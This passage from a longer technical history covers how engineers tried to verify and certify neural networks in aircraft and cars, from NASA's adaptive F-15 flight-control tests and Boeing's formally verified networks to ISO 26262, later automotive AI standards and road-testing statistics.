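In one test, the flight computer held the left stabilator in a fixed position. The stabilators are the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one stuck, pulling back on the stick produced half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

Two pilots flew in formation and rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for holding its position precisely. Their ratings for the same task with the jammed surface were:

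| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Neutral | B | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The engineers had expected the failure to make the aircraft much harder to fly, leaving the networks plenty to improve. Instead, the pilots learned to cope, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. The comparison is hard to interpret because the pilots and the networks were both adapting to the failure, and perhaps to each other.

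Pitch control generally improved with the networks on. In one case, Pilot A said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one, and measured unwanted roll was about 30% lower. But Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight in the pitch network, which fed roll commands into pitch. According to their model, a larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the harmful effect. The roll network never learned this larger weight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone might have fixed this, but it could also have made the networks too sensitive.

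The network had only 23 weights, so engineers could find the cause of the fault by changing one weight at a time in a model. That would be much harder with a deep network. Even with such a small network, nobody had predicted the fault before the flights, though the team had simulated the system and chosen the dead zone deliberately.

### Weights that did not settle

In another test, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the control feedback could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. At the most severe setting flown with the networks on, the margin was 5.0 decibels, compared with 1.7 with them off, so the feedback could weaken by about 44% instead of 18%.

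However, the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the networks kept strengthening the feedback, and one weight reached its limit. Feedback that is too strong can make the airframe vibrate dangerously. The learning rule responded only to control errors, not to how close the aircraft was to instability, so it would have reacted only once oscillations had begun.

### Why airliners did not get the system

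FlightGlobal reported that NASA also had commercial airliners in mind. But in *Validating AI driven systems*, an April message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2017) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody in aerospace could yet see how to validate adaptive networks for civil use. He thought fixed networks were rather easier because mathematics can in principle describe them, even if the mathematics is hard.

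Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, had set out the difficulties while the F-15 work was still recent. To certify software under DO-178B, a developer must show that it behaves in service as it did during verification. A learning controller makes this hard to show for three reasons:

- Learning may end in the wrong place. If the error curve has two valleys, a program that always moves downhill can stop in the shallower one, depending on where it starts. Engineers cannot fix the starting point in advance, because the controller may have to restart in flight.
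- Learning may take too long. A damaged aircraft may need useful corrections within a few seconds, and engineers could guarantee such a time only by making assumptions about the aircraft and the starting conditions.
- Learning may itself become unstable and send wildly varying commands to the controls.

Rebooting an adaptive controller when something goes wrong is also a poor remedy because, as Ladkin pointed out, it erases what the controller has learned, which might put the aircraft in even more danger.

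Certification was probably the main obstacle, but the flights gave only weak evidence that it was worth overcoming. The networks helped in some respects but also caused a new problem, and the pilots adapted surprisingly well without them. Jacklin and colleagues advised using learning only where engineers cannot predict how the vehicle will behave. For ordinary flight, controller settings calculated beforehand for each speed and altitude already worked.

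### Verification guidance from the F-15 work

The project also led engineers to write about verification. In *Verification and Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Applications* (June 2002), Mackall, Nelson and Schumman thanked Timothy Smith of Boeing, among others, for answering questions and providing expertise. Taylor, Darrah and Moats wrote in *Verification and validation of neural networks* (2003) that neural networks did not fit existing ways of developing and certifying software, and that testing a network on data similar to its training data was one of the few methods available.

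Two of them later wrote a book with a third engineer, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007). It supplemented IEEE 1012-1998, a general standard for verifying and validating software. The book grew out of NASA's need to check networks in safety-critical and mission-critical research. Taylor had worked on getting intelligent flight-control systems approved for flight.

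Engineers therefore had published guidance on neural networks eight years before interest surged in 2015. It predated both the discovery of adversarial examples and the tools that could prove anything about a network with hundreds of ReLUs. Pullum and colleagues extended an existing standard instead of writing a new one, much as Wilkinson and colleagues later recommended for DO-178C.

### TaxiNet and the DARPA programme

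TaxiNet, a later Boeing network, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images so that a controller can steer it along the centre line. The F-15 networks took in a few flight measurements, such as the pitch error, whereas TaxiNet takes in images made up of many thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone.

The controller acts on the estimated position, so whether an error persists from image to image matters as much as its size. Suppose a long shadow makes the network place the aircraft 2 metres too far left in every image. The controller steers right until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 metres to the right of the line. If the error instead alternates between 2 metres left and 2 metres right, its average size is the same, but the steering corrections mostly cancel out and the aircraft stays close to the line.

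The requirement for the whole system is easy to write down, for example "stay within 3 metres of the centre line". Turning this into a requirement for the network is much harder, as it is for a network that recognises runways. Cofer raised the possibility of measuring how well training data cover different scenarios instead of different pixels. Eight times of day, five kinds of weather and 20 positions, for instance, give 800 scenarios, a manageable number. But this only helps if someone has thought to include whatever causes the failure, such as the shadow.

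Much of the public evidence on verifying Boeing's networks comes from Assured Autonomy, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that aimed to provide continuing assurance for physical systems with learned components. DARPA brought universities and companies together. One university team, for example, worked with Northrop Grumman on underwater vehicles.

Imperial College London's *Assured Autonomy* dates the college's part of the programme to 2018–2022. The group there set out to verify neural networks in isolation, as well as how learned components interact with one another and with their surroundings. A taxiing system needs both kinds of verification because each steering command changes the next image.

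### Imperial's study of two Boeing networks

Three Boeing researchers and four from Imperial published a study of two other Boeing networks in 2021. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, used Venus, a verifier that turns a question about a ReLU network into an optimisation problem. It gives each ReLU a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input sum x lies between −M and M, four constraints describe its output y:

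- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ M × d
- y ≤ x + M × (1 − d)

When d is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When d is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The commercial solver Gurobi then looks for switch settings and an input that break the required property. If none exist, Venus has proved the property.

Venus also works out which switches depend on each other, so that the solver can skip impossible combinations.

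The first network classified images of obstacles as vehicles, people or new objects. Boeing trained it only on vehicles and people, then tested whether it would flag pictures of aeroplanes as new. The network gave a confidence for each of the two known classes, which added up to 1, and if neither reached its threshold, the system reported a new object. With the chosen thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 20% and the overall error rate 30%. The approach depends on the network having low confidence for unfamiliar objects, but earlier research had shown that image classifiers can be highly confident about meaningless patterns.

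Each image contained 195,075 numbers, and the network had roughly 100,000 neurons. At first this problem was too large for Venus. The team made it manageable by exploiting how each neuron in an image network's early layers depends on only a small patch of the layer before. With this network's filters, a neuron in the first layer depends on just 75 of the 195,075 numbers.

They then picked 20 correctly labelled images at random and asked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the label, with a limit of two hours per image.

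| Largest change to any pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Kouvaros and colleagues correctly concluded that the network was robust to the smallest changes, but this result is weaker than it sounds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. The changes in the first two rows are too small for such a file to store, so each proof covers only one storable image, the original. At 0.01, which allows changes of up to two levels, Venus proved robustness for none of the images and found counterexamples for half of them, including one in which the network classified a vehicle as a "new object".

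The study does show that a verifier could handle a network of this size, a considerable advance on the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. It also produced counterexamples that Boeing could add to the training data.

### A network that calls off a landing

The second network was for aircraft landing at airports without a control tower. It estimated the probability of a collision with a vehicle on the ground, and the aircraft abandoned the landing if the probability exceeded a threshold. Boeing trained it in a simplified simulation of a Cessna 208 and other vehicles in a square area 10 kilometres across.

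The network had eight inputs: the two position coordinates, heading and speed of both the aircraft and the vehicle. It had two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs each, and its last neuron used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Venus cannot handle sigmoids, so the team had it check whether z stayed above or below ln 3 (about 1.10), where the sigmoid reaches their threshold of 0.75.

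The researchers took 50 simulated situations that led to a collision and 50 that did not, all of which the network had judged correctly. They then allowed all eight inputs to change at once by up to a set amount. In the safe situations, no change of up to 1.5 could trigger the alarm. In the collision situations, the alarm was guaranteed to stay on in 48 of the 50 for changes of up to 0.5, in 47 for up to 1, and in 45 for up to 1.5. Venus completed every check in less than a second.

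The failures were missed alarms, which are more dangerous than false ones because they let the aircraft land in the path of a vehicle. Kouvaros and colleagues suggested that some of them might not be faults, because a large enough change to the inputs can turn a collision into a near miss, in which case the alarm should stop. This explanation is reasonable, but it means local robustness was not quite the right requirement. Someone would have to simulate each changed situation to find out whether the aircraft would have hit the vehicle.

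They also changed one input at a time, since a single sensor is more likely to fail than all of them. Changing the vehicle's speed by up to 1 could silence the alarm in three of 50 collision situations, compared with one for each of the other inputs. They suggested that a slower vehicle might never reach the aircraft's path. A difference of two situations only hints that speed matters most.

### The aircraft that did not turn away

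Robustness tests of this kind start from a situation that the network has already judged correctly. In a 2023 study, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check whether another Boeing collision-avoidance network followed more general rules over whole ranges of inputs. The network had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. Osipychev, who worked at Boeing, had also taken part in the Imperial study.

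Cofer summarised two results in a talk that May. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away. But it did not do so when the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance used in the analysis, which Cofer classed as unintended behaviour.

The test the network failed was more urgent than the easier one it passed, because an approaching aircraft leaves much less time to react. Two aircraft that start 2,750 metres apart and fly straight at each other at 60 metres per second meet in about 23 seconds. If they instead fly in the same direction and the one behind is 10 metres per second faster, it takes 275 seconds to catch up.

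After this finding, the developers still had to correct the network, and Cofer listed how to improve reinforcement learning results as an open question. Adding a reward for turning away might fix this case but make another worse, so the developers would have to repeat the checks after retraining. Cofer also asked how much of the input space the analysis had covered, since a rule proved for one part of that space may not hold elsewhere.

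Collins also worked on containing such faults. In a collision-avoidance demonstration, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated a route around the other aircraft. A separate program predicted where both routes would lead and selected one. The team tested the system with different encounters, a moving storm cell, and a network they had deliberately made defective. This design is close to the Simplex architecture that Rushby had recommended, and it suits collision avoidance because a backup planner can take over in flight. It is less clear what should back up a camera-based system like TaxiNet if the camera is the only source of position.

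### The claimed requests of 2015 and 2016

The claim that Boeing, Siemens and Bosch approached research groups around 2015 and 2016 is plausible, but the public record of Boeing's joint work with verification groups begins later. The Imperial study appeared in 2021, and its acknowledgements list a DARPA contract that, judging by its number, dates from the 2018 fiscal year. The Collins study followed in 2023. Companies and universities usually talk before a contract begins, so earlier contact is likely, but these documents do not show who approached whom.

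Researchers' accounts do not settle the matter either. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio dates his work on verifying machine-learning models to 2015–2020. The 2015 start fits the claim, but his timeline does not mention a request from a company. When Silverman asked him about the work in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, Lomuscio explained the need for proofs by citing a self-driving Uber car that had killed a pedestrian.

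In slides from September 2018 titled *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska noted "much interest" from technology companies, healthcare and the car industry. She was describing the rise of deep learning, so her remark doesn't show that these industries were asking for networks to be verified.

*Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) is still the clearest early record of company support. It describes Intel's sponsorship of the Stanford team, but Intel made chips rather than aircraft, cars or trains.

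Boeing's interest in verifying neural networks predates 2015. By 2002 the company was a partner in a project with an explicit verification objective, and one of its employees helped with a NASA report on the subject that year. If Boeing did approach researchers in 2015 or 2016, it was returning to an old problem with much larger networks.

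## Car software: ISO 26262 applied to a learned pedestrian detector

In late 2011, within weeks of DO-178C's publication, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, its safety standard for car electronics and software. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for cars, and the first edition covered mass-produced passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. ISO expected programmers to write the software. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images fits some parts of the standard well and others hardly at all.

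The standard defines a hazard as anything that could injure people through "malfunctioning behaviour" of the system under development. Developers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. The grades determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Level D calls for the most rigorous work, and a hazard below level A needs only ordinary quality management.

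### Grading a missed pedestrian

If a car's automatic emergency braking relies on a learned pedestrian detector, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for someone crossing the road. ISO 26262 scores a hazard up to 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, and its table of levels amounts to adding up the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The collision could kill someone, so severity is 3. The car meets pedestrians on almost every trip, so exposure is 4. If most drivers would still see the person and brake, controllability is 2, so the total is 9 and the hazard is level C.

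The controllability scale assumes that somebody is at the wheel. Without a driver, the obvious score is 3, which raises the hazard to level D, but Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, asked what score a developer should assign to a fully autonomous car.

Part 6 of the standard lists software methods, with a grade of recommendation for each level. These are its methods for handling errors in the software architecture:

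| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as repeating a calculation | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Independent parallel redundancy | – | – | recommended | highly recommended |
| Error-correcting codes for data | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |

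A network can satisfy all of this, but the word "malfunctioning" is hard to apply to it. Suppose the detector misses a woman in a wheelchair because its training images contained very few wheelchairs. The camera and processor work correctly, and the code runs the trained network as its developers intended. The detector has failed to meet a requirement to detect every pedestrian, but if the requirement is to reproduce the trained network, the detector has met it and the standard arguably has no hazard to consider.

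### The missing specification

ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify each component completely and check each stage of the design against the stage before. In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues, writing about driver assistance, objected that nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki took up this objection in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). People recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly from examples, and the rules always leave cases out.

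A training set takes the place of the missing specification, but it gives the correct output only for the finite number of examples it contains. A rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" covers every obstacle, including those its author never imagined. Dangerous cases also tend to be rare, so they may be scarce even in a training set that represents ordinary traffic accurately.

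In August 2016, the verification company Foretellix published a blog post on the same difficulty, describing learned systems as having "a resume but no spec". The post also pointed out that if a developer adds images of wheelchair users to the training set and retrains, the detector may recognise the wheelchairs in the tests but still miss one seen from behind. Only a lot more testing could reveal whether the developer had fixed the whole fault.

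Salay and colleagues, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought the gap was only partial. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but developers can trace it to the hazard it addresses. They can also specify what the training data must contain, check the data against that, and write partial specifications. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, so the car can discard any taller detection as a false alarm.

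In a longer report the following year, two of the three used 8 feet instead. The tallest man on record stood about 8 feet 11 inches, and an adult carrying a child on their shoulders can come close to 8 feet. A filter set too low would discard real pedestrians the network had found, so even the simplest partial rule needs its own evidence.

### Five places where the standard and the network conflict

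Salay and colleagues reviewed all ten parts of ISO 26262 and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment. One is the hazard analysis in Part 3. A driver who trusts the emergency braking too much may stop watching the road, and years of assistance may erode the skill needed to take over. Either can cause a crash without a malfunction, so Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the definition of hazard to include harmful interactions between people and vehicles.

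Salay and colleagues were less worried about faults and failures. Networks have faults of their own, such as a badly chosen layout or bad training data, and they recommended that the standard require tools designed to find them. Because such a fault can only make the output wrong for some inputs, as an ordinary bug does, they thought the existing failure analysis applied. That seems right, but it doesn't help the analyst predict which inputs the network will get wrong, and adversarial examples had shown that these can be almost identical to inputs it gets right.

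For functions that nobody can specify completely, they recommended requiring partial specifications, data requirements and measures of data coverage instead of a complete specification. They doubted that more or better data alone could make the error rate low enough at the higher levels, so the car would also need a way to tolerate errors. For example, it could use two detectors with different designs and training sets that raise an alert when they disagree.

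The benefit of using two detectors depends on how independent their errors are. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If the second detector also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first misses, both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Separately trained digit classifiers often made the same mistakes on altered images, so developers would have to measure how often both detectors miss the same pedestrian.

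The standard also conflicts with using a single network for a whole task, because it expects small components that people can understand separately. NVIDIA's steering network turned camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate component for finding the lane or planning a path. Retraining such a network can arbitrarily change any internal structure that has emerged in it. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage this design and should allow learning only inside individual components.

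The remaining area is the list of methods in Part 6. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They rated each of the 34 for a unit that happens to be a learned model:

- Some methods work as they are, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Testing at boundary values is one. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
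- Some need adapting. In a walk-through, reviewers follow the program step by step, which they can't usefully do with a table of weights.
- About 40%, or roughly 14 of the 34, do not apply at all. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes means nothing in a network.

Much of Part 6 therefore still applies, and the methods that apply unchanged include many that the standard highly recommends. But most of those recommendations are for the lower integrity levels, so they are less help with a detector at level C or D. The percentage also weights every method equally, even though losing the ban on recursion does a network no harm and losing code inspection removes one of the main reasons to trust the software.

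Salay and colleagues proposed restating the standard's methods in terms of their purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clearer to reviewers, so the standard could ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and leave the choice of technique open. This would also remove a bias towards languages like C and Java. The change would help with neural networks only once someone had developed a technique that makes them clear.

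### What Swedish vehicle makers asked

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on SMILE, a project in which a Swedish group put similar questions to people who build vehicles. The partners were the research institute RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, the carmaker Volvo Cars (a separate company), and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. They held six workshops at monthly meetings while the researchers reviewed the literature. A survey of 49 practitioners followed in July and August 2017.

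Participants kept returning to robustness, a term they tended to use loosely for "something you can trust". The researchers made it concrete with the example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal the system misses, or brake hard for one that isn't there and be struck from behind. Participants wanted few errors of either kind, even at dusk, in rain or with the sun in the lens. However, lowering the threshold for reporting an animal reduces misses but increases false alarms.

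The participants, who included car and truck makers, also asked whether images recorded by cars could be used to train systems for trucks. A truck's camera sits higher, so the same animal looks different. There was no agreed way to measure how closely training data match the conditions in which a vehicle will operate.

ISO 26262 did not answer several of their questions. They did not know whether a network counts as a software unit or as a larger component, what complete test coverage means for it, or which accuracy figures belong in its requirements. They also asked whether developers could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure.

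That last idea is attractive because ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures and sets numerical targets for them. For level D the target is below one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so if every error counted as a dangerous failure, it would have to make fewer than one error in 3.6 trillion images. Most errors on a single image do no harm, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. But unlike the failure of a worn-out chip, a network's errors depend on what the camera sees, so a network that misses a wheelchair in one image will probably miss it in the next ten. An error rate averaged over all images would hide the fact that these misses occur in a row.

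The participants favoured a "safety cage", a supervisor that checks whether each input resembles the training data and hands control to conventional software if it doesn't. Borg and colleagues thought the techniques for recognising unfamiliar inputs were ready for this. Boeing's obstacle classifier had an overall error rate of 30% when it had to flag aeroplanes as new objects, which suggests that Borg and colleagues were too optimistic, at least about supervisors that rely on the network's own confidence.

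In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation, but only ten thought the organisation was well prepared to verify such systems. Respondents considered simulated test cases the most promising remedy. Twenty worked mainly on cars, 14 in aerospace and five on railways. The researchers recruited them through the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, so people already interested in the subject were probably over-represented.

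The project is also some of the better evidence of early industrial interest in verifying deep networks. Two vehicle makers took part in the research, and Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded it under a grant whose number begins with 2016. These facts do not show which partner proposed the project.

### Driving until the statistics are good enough

A carmaker without a specification might hope to prove its car safe by driving it. In April 2016, Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research institute, calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which gives 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the calculation applies the binomial distribution to this rate at 95% confidence. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since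 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles, the distance they would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The most that any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles, according to Paddock in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016). Even without a death, those miles would have shown only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 210 times the human rate.

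The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Within days, engineers on a system-safety mailing list looked for a way to reduce the test mileage. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that this would take a million miles, or a year's driving for 100 cars. Thomas replied the same morning that this holds only if the test cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

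Counting crashes makes testing much more practical. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, testing would likewise require only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. But Bishop's argument works better for people inside the car than for pedestrians, who have no seat belts or airbags. A car could have few crashes overall and still be unusually likely to hit pedestrians, because those collisions would barely change the total.

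Any mileage also comes from one version of the software. Salay and colleagues noted that retraining can produce a very different network, even on the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. A developer who retrains the detector after 200 million miles would have to argue that those miles are still evidence for the new version.

Koopman and Wagner finished their paper before RAND's report came out but reached a similar view of road testing. They called autonomy based on machine learning "brittle" and thought its requirements were only implicit in the training data, so testers had no explicit requirements to test against. In a message to the same mailing list, Koopman said that validating machine learning was a tough problem, and so was deciding how ISO 26262 fits in.

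Koopman and Wagner proposed introducing cars in easy conditions first and relaxing the limits in stages, injecting faults to provoke rare failures sooner, and pairing each complex function with a simpler monitor. They thought that certifying the learning algorithms themselves was still a long way off, but that this kind of architecture could make it possible to apply existing safety methods. A monitor can easily check that a planned path stays clear of solid objects, but a simple monitor that notices a missed pedestrian is much harder to build, because it would have to recognise pedestrians too.

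### Adapting the standard line by line

Borg and colleagues did not believe in quick fixes to ISO 26262 and expected the industry to need new standards. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) instead went through every requirement in Part 6, keeping those that still worked, rewriting others and adding new ones. They counted 83 methods, eight more than in their earlier count. The list contains eight coding guidelines, which the earlier count may have left out.

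They also estimated how much a developer loses without a specification, and how much if people cannot interpret the model. A highly recommended method counted 2 and a recommended one counted 1. If a level has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and one of the highly recommended methods becomes unusable, the score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. These are the averages over the four levels:

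| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A deep pedestrian detector has both problems, a case the estimate doesn't cover. Losing a second resource can't make more methods usable, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain.

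The first new requirement is that, before any training begins, engineers must decide whether they can specify the function completely, and program it if they can. They can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or laser scanners and ordinary signal processing can do it. An obstacle detector also finds pedestrians, so it may be enough for avoiding them. The range would have to be longer in practice, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately.

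Some driving decisions depend on recognising a person, because a pedestrian may step off the kerb without warning. A car that treats pedestrians and litter bins alike will either drive too close to people or slow down needlessly for every bin. Salay and Czarnecki proposed letting the learned detector improve the driving within limits that a programmed obstacle detector enforces.

For the learned part, they asked for the strongest partial specification available, made up of several kinds of rule:

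- A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian. "Less than 8 feet tall" was their example.
- A sufficient condition is enough to make something a pedestrian, such as having two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, all properly connected, in a standing posture.
- An invariant is a change that must not alter the answer. If F is the detector and g is an operation that moves the picture one pixel to the right, then F(g(image)) must equal F(image). Adding snow to the scene should not change the answer either.

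The sufficient condition also fits a shop mannequin. Salay and Czarnecki suggested using context to exclude objects in shop windows, but the rules would then have to define a shop window. They recognised this as a "grounding" problem, since "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Invariants avoid much of this problem because they compare two answers without specifying which is right, but this means a detector that misses the wheelchair in both pictures still satisfies the invariant. Developers can use invariants to generate test images, and a verifier can try to prove them.

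Two of their conclusions about testing are stricter than common practice in machine learning. ISO 26262 treats a software error on a known input as something developers can remove, so they must investigate every failure on the test set, at every integrity level. If a detector finds 99% of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set, developers must explain the 100 it missed. They must also check that the detector passed for the right reason. The husky classifier that had learned to detect snow would have failed this check. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, also wanted testers to be able to observe this at points inside the system.

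The adaptation shows that ISO 26262 could accommodate a learned component without losing its structure. It is weaker evidence that a developer could comply in 2018, because many of the new requirements depended on unfinished research. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged this and described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as still in its infancy. Borg and colleagues took a similar view.

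### New standards for failures without a malfunction

ISO 21448, a separate document from ISO 26262, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. This includes a detector that misses a wheelchair. ISO issued the document as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

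Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and then improve the system or restrict its use. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing and analysis should uncover unknown hazards, and design changes should remove them or reduce their risk. Developers must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

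Salay and Czarnecki, working from a draft of ISO 21448, noted that it addressed performance limits in the hazard analysis and in whole-vehicle tests but had no counterpart to ISO 26262's Part 6 on software development. The published standard also leaves developers to justify how much risk is acceptable and when they have searched long enough for unknown hazards. Even testing a hundred new scenarios without finding a new trigger for hazardous behavior gives little evidence about scenarios of a different kind.

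Average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers cause the deaths of eight car occupants and two pedestrians over some distance, while an automated fleet causes the deaths of three occupants and four pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but pedestrian deaths double. In December 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message to the system-safety list, gave this kind of risk transfer as one reason why a good overall failure rate is not enough.

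ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles directly. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers the life of a learned component, from its safety requirements and data to its testing and monitoring on the road. Developers must assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough for its use. Much of this, especially the attention to data requirements, resembles what the Waterloo researchers had proposed.

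In 2026 the developer of a pedestrian detector therefore had a recognised process to follow, which had not existed in 2016. The process does not define a pedestrian, set a general pass mark for accuracy or provide a method of proof for large vision networks. After the detector missed the woman in the wheelchair, its developers would have to trace the failure to the training data, collect more images of wheelchair users, and justify the number they chose. Engineers at Bosch had begun working on how to justify such choices years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared.

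## Bosch: arguing that a learned perception function is safe

Bosch supplies carmakers with brakes, sensors and driver-assistance systems. Its engineers found, as others had, that ISO 26262 offered little help with a learned detector, so they tried to argue from first principles that such a detector was safe. In 2017 three of them published an outline of this argument for a network that finds objects in camera images. The same year, the company's artificial-intelligence centre showed that one faint noise pattern could make a network miss most of the pedestrians in street scenes.

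### What was pressing on a car supplier

With driver assistance, a person remains in charge, so the system can switch itself off if the camera fails. From level 3 of the industry's five levels of automation, the driver may look away from the road, and the car has to keep working after a fault and interpret the traffic by itself. Engineers call this highly automated driving, and machine learning looked like the best way for the car to recognize its surroundings.

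NVIDIA developed a neural network to steer cars. Urs Muller and Beat Flepp joined the company in 2015 to work on self-driving software. The team wanted to avoid writing rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. An earlier project with a similar approach, a radio-controlled car called DAVE, had crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings, and the team later wrote in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) that success on public roads had been far from certain.

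Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator that shifted recorded video to match the virtual car's position. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator recorded an intervention, which counted as six seconds of human steering. Steering itself for 98% of the time on the road would therefore leave 72 seconds of human steering an hour, or 12 interventions. The real car also drove 10 miles on a New Jersey motorway without any interventions. This kind of score does not distinguish a drift on an empty road from a drift towards a cyclist.

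On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car did not recognise the lorry crossing its path, and Tesla had not designed it to. In September 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also faulted Tesla's design for letting him disengage from driving for long periods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, and neither agency found that a neural network had failed.

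Bosch's 2017 safety case cites neither of these events. They show what the industry was discussing at the time, but don't establish why Bosch did the work.

### The safety case of 2017

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) presents its safety case as a tree diagram, with one claim at the top and narrower claims and evidence below it.

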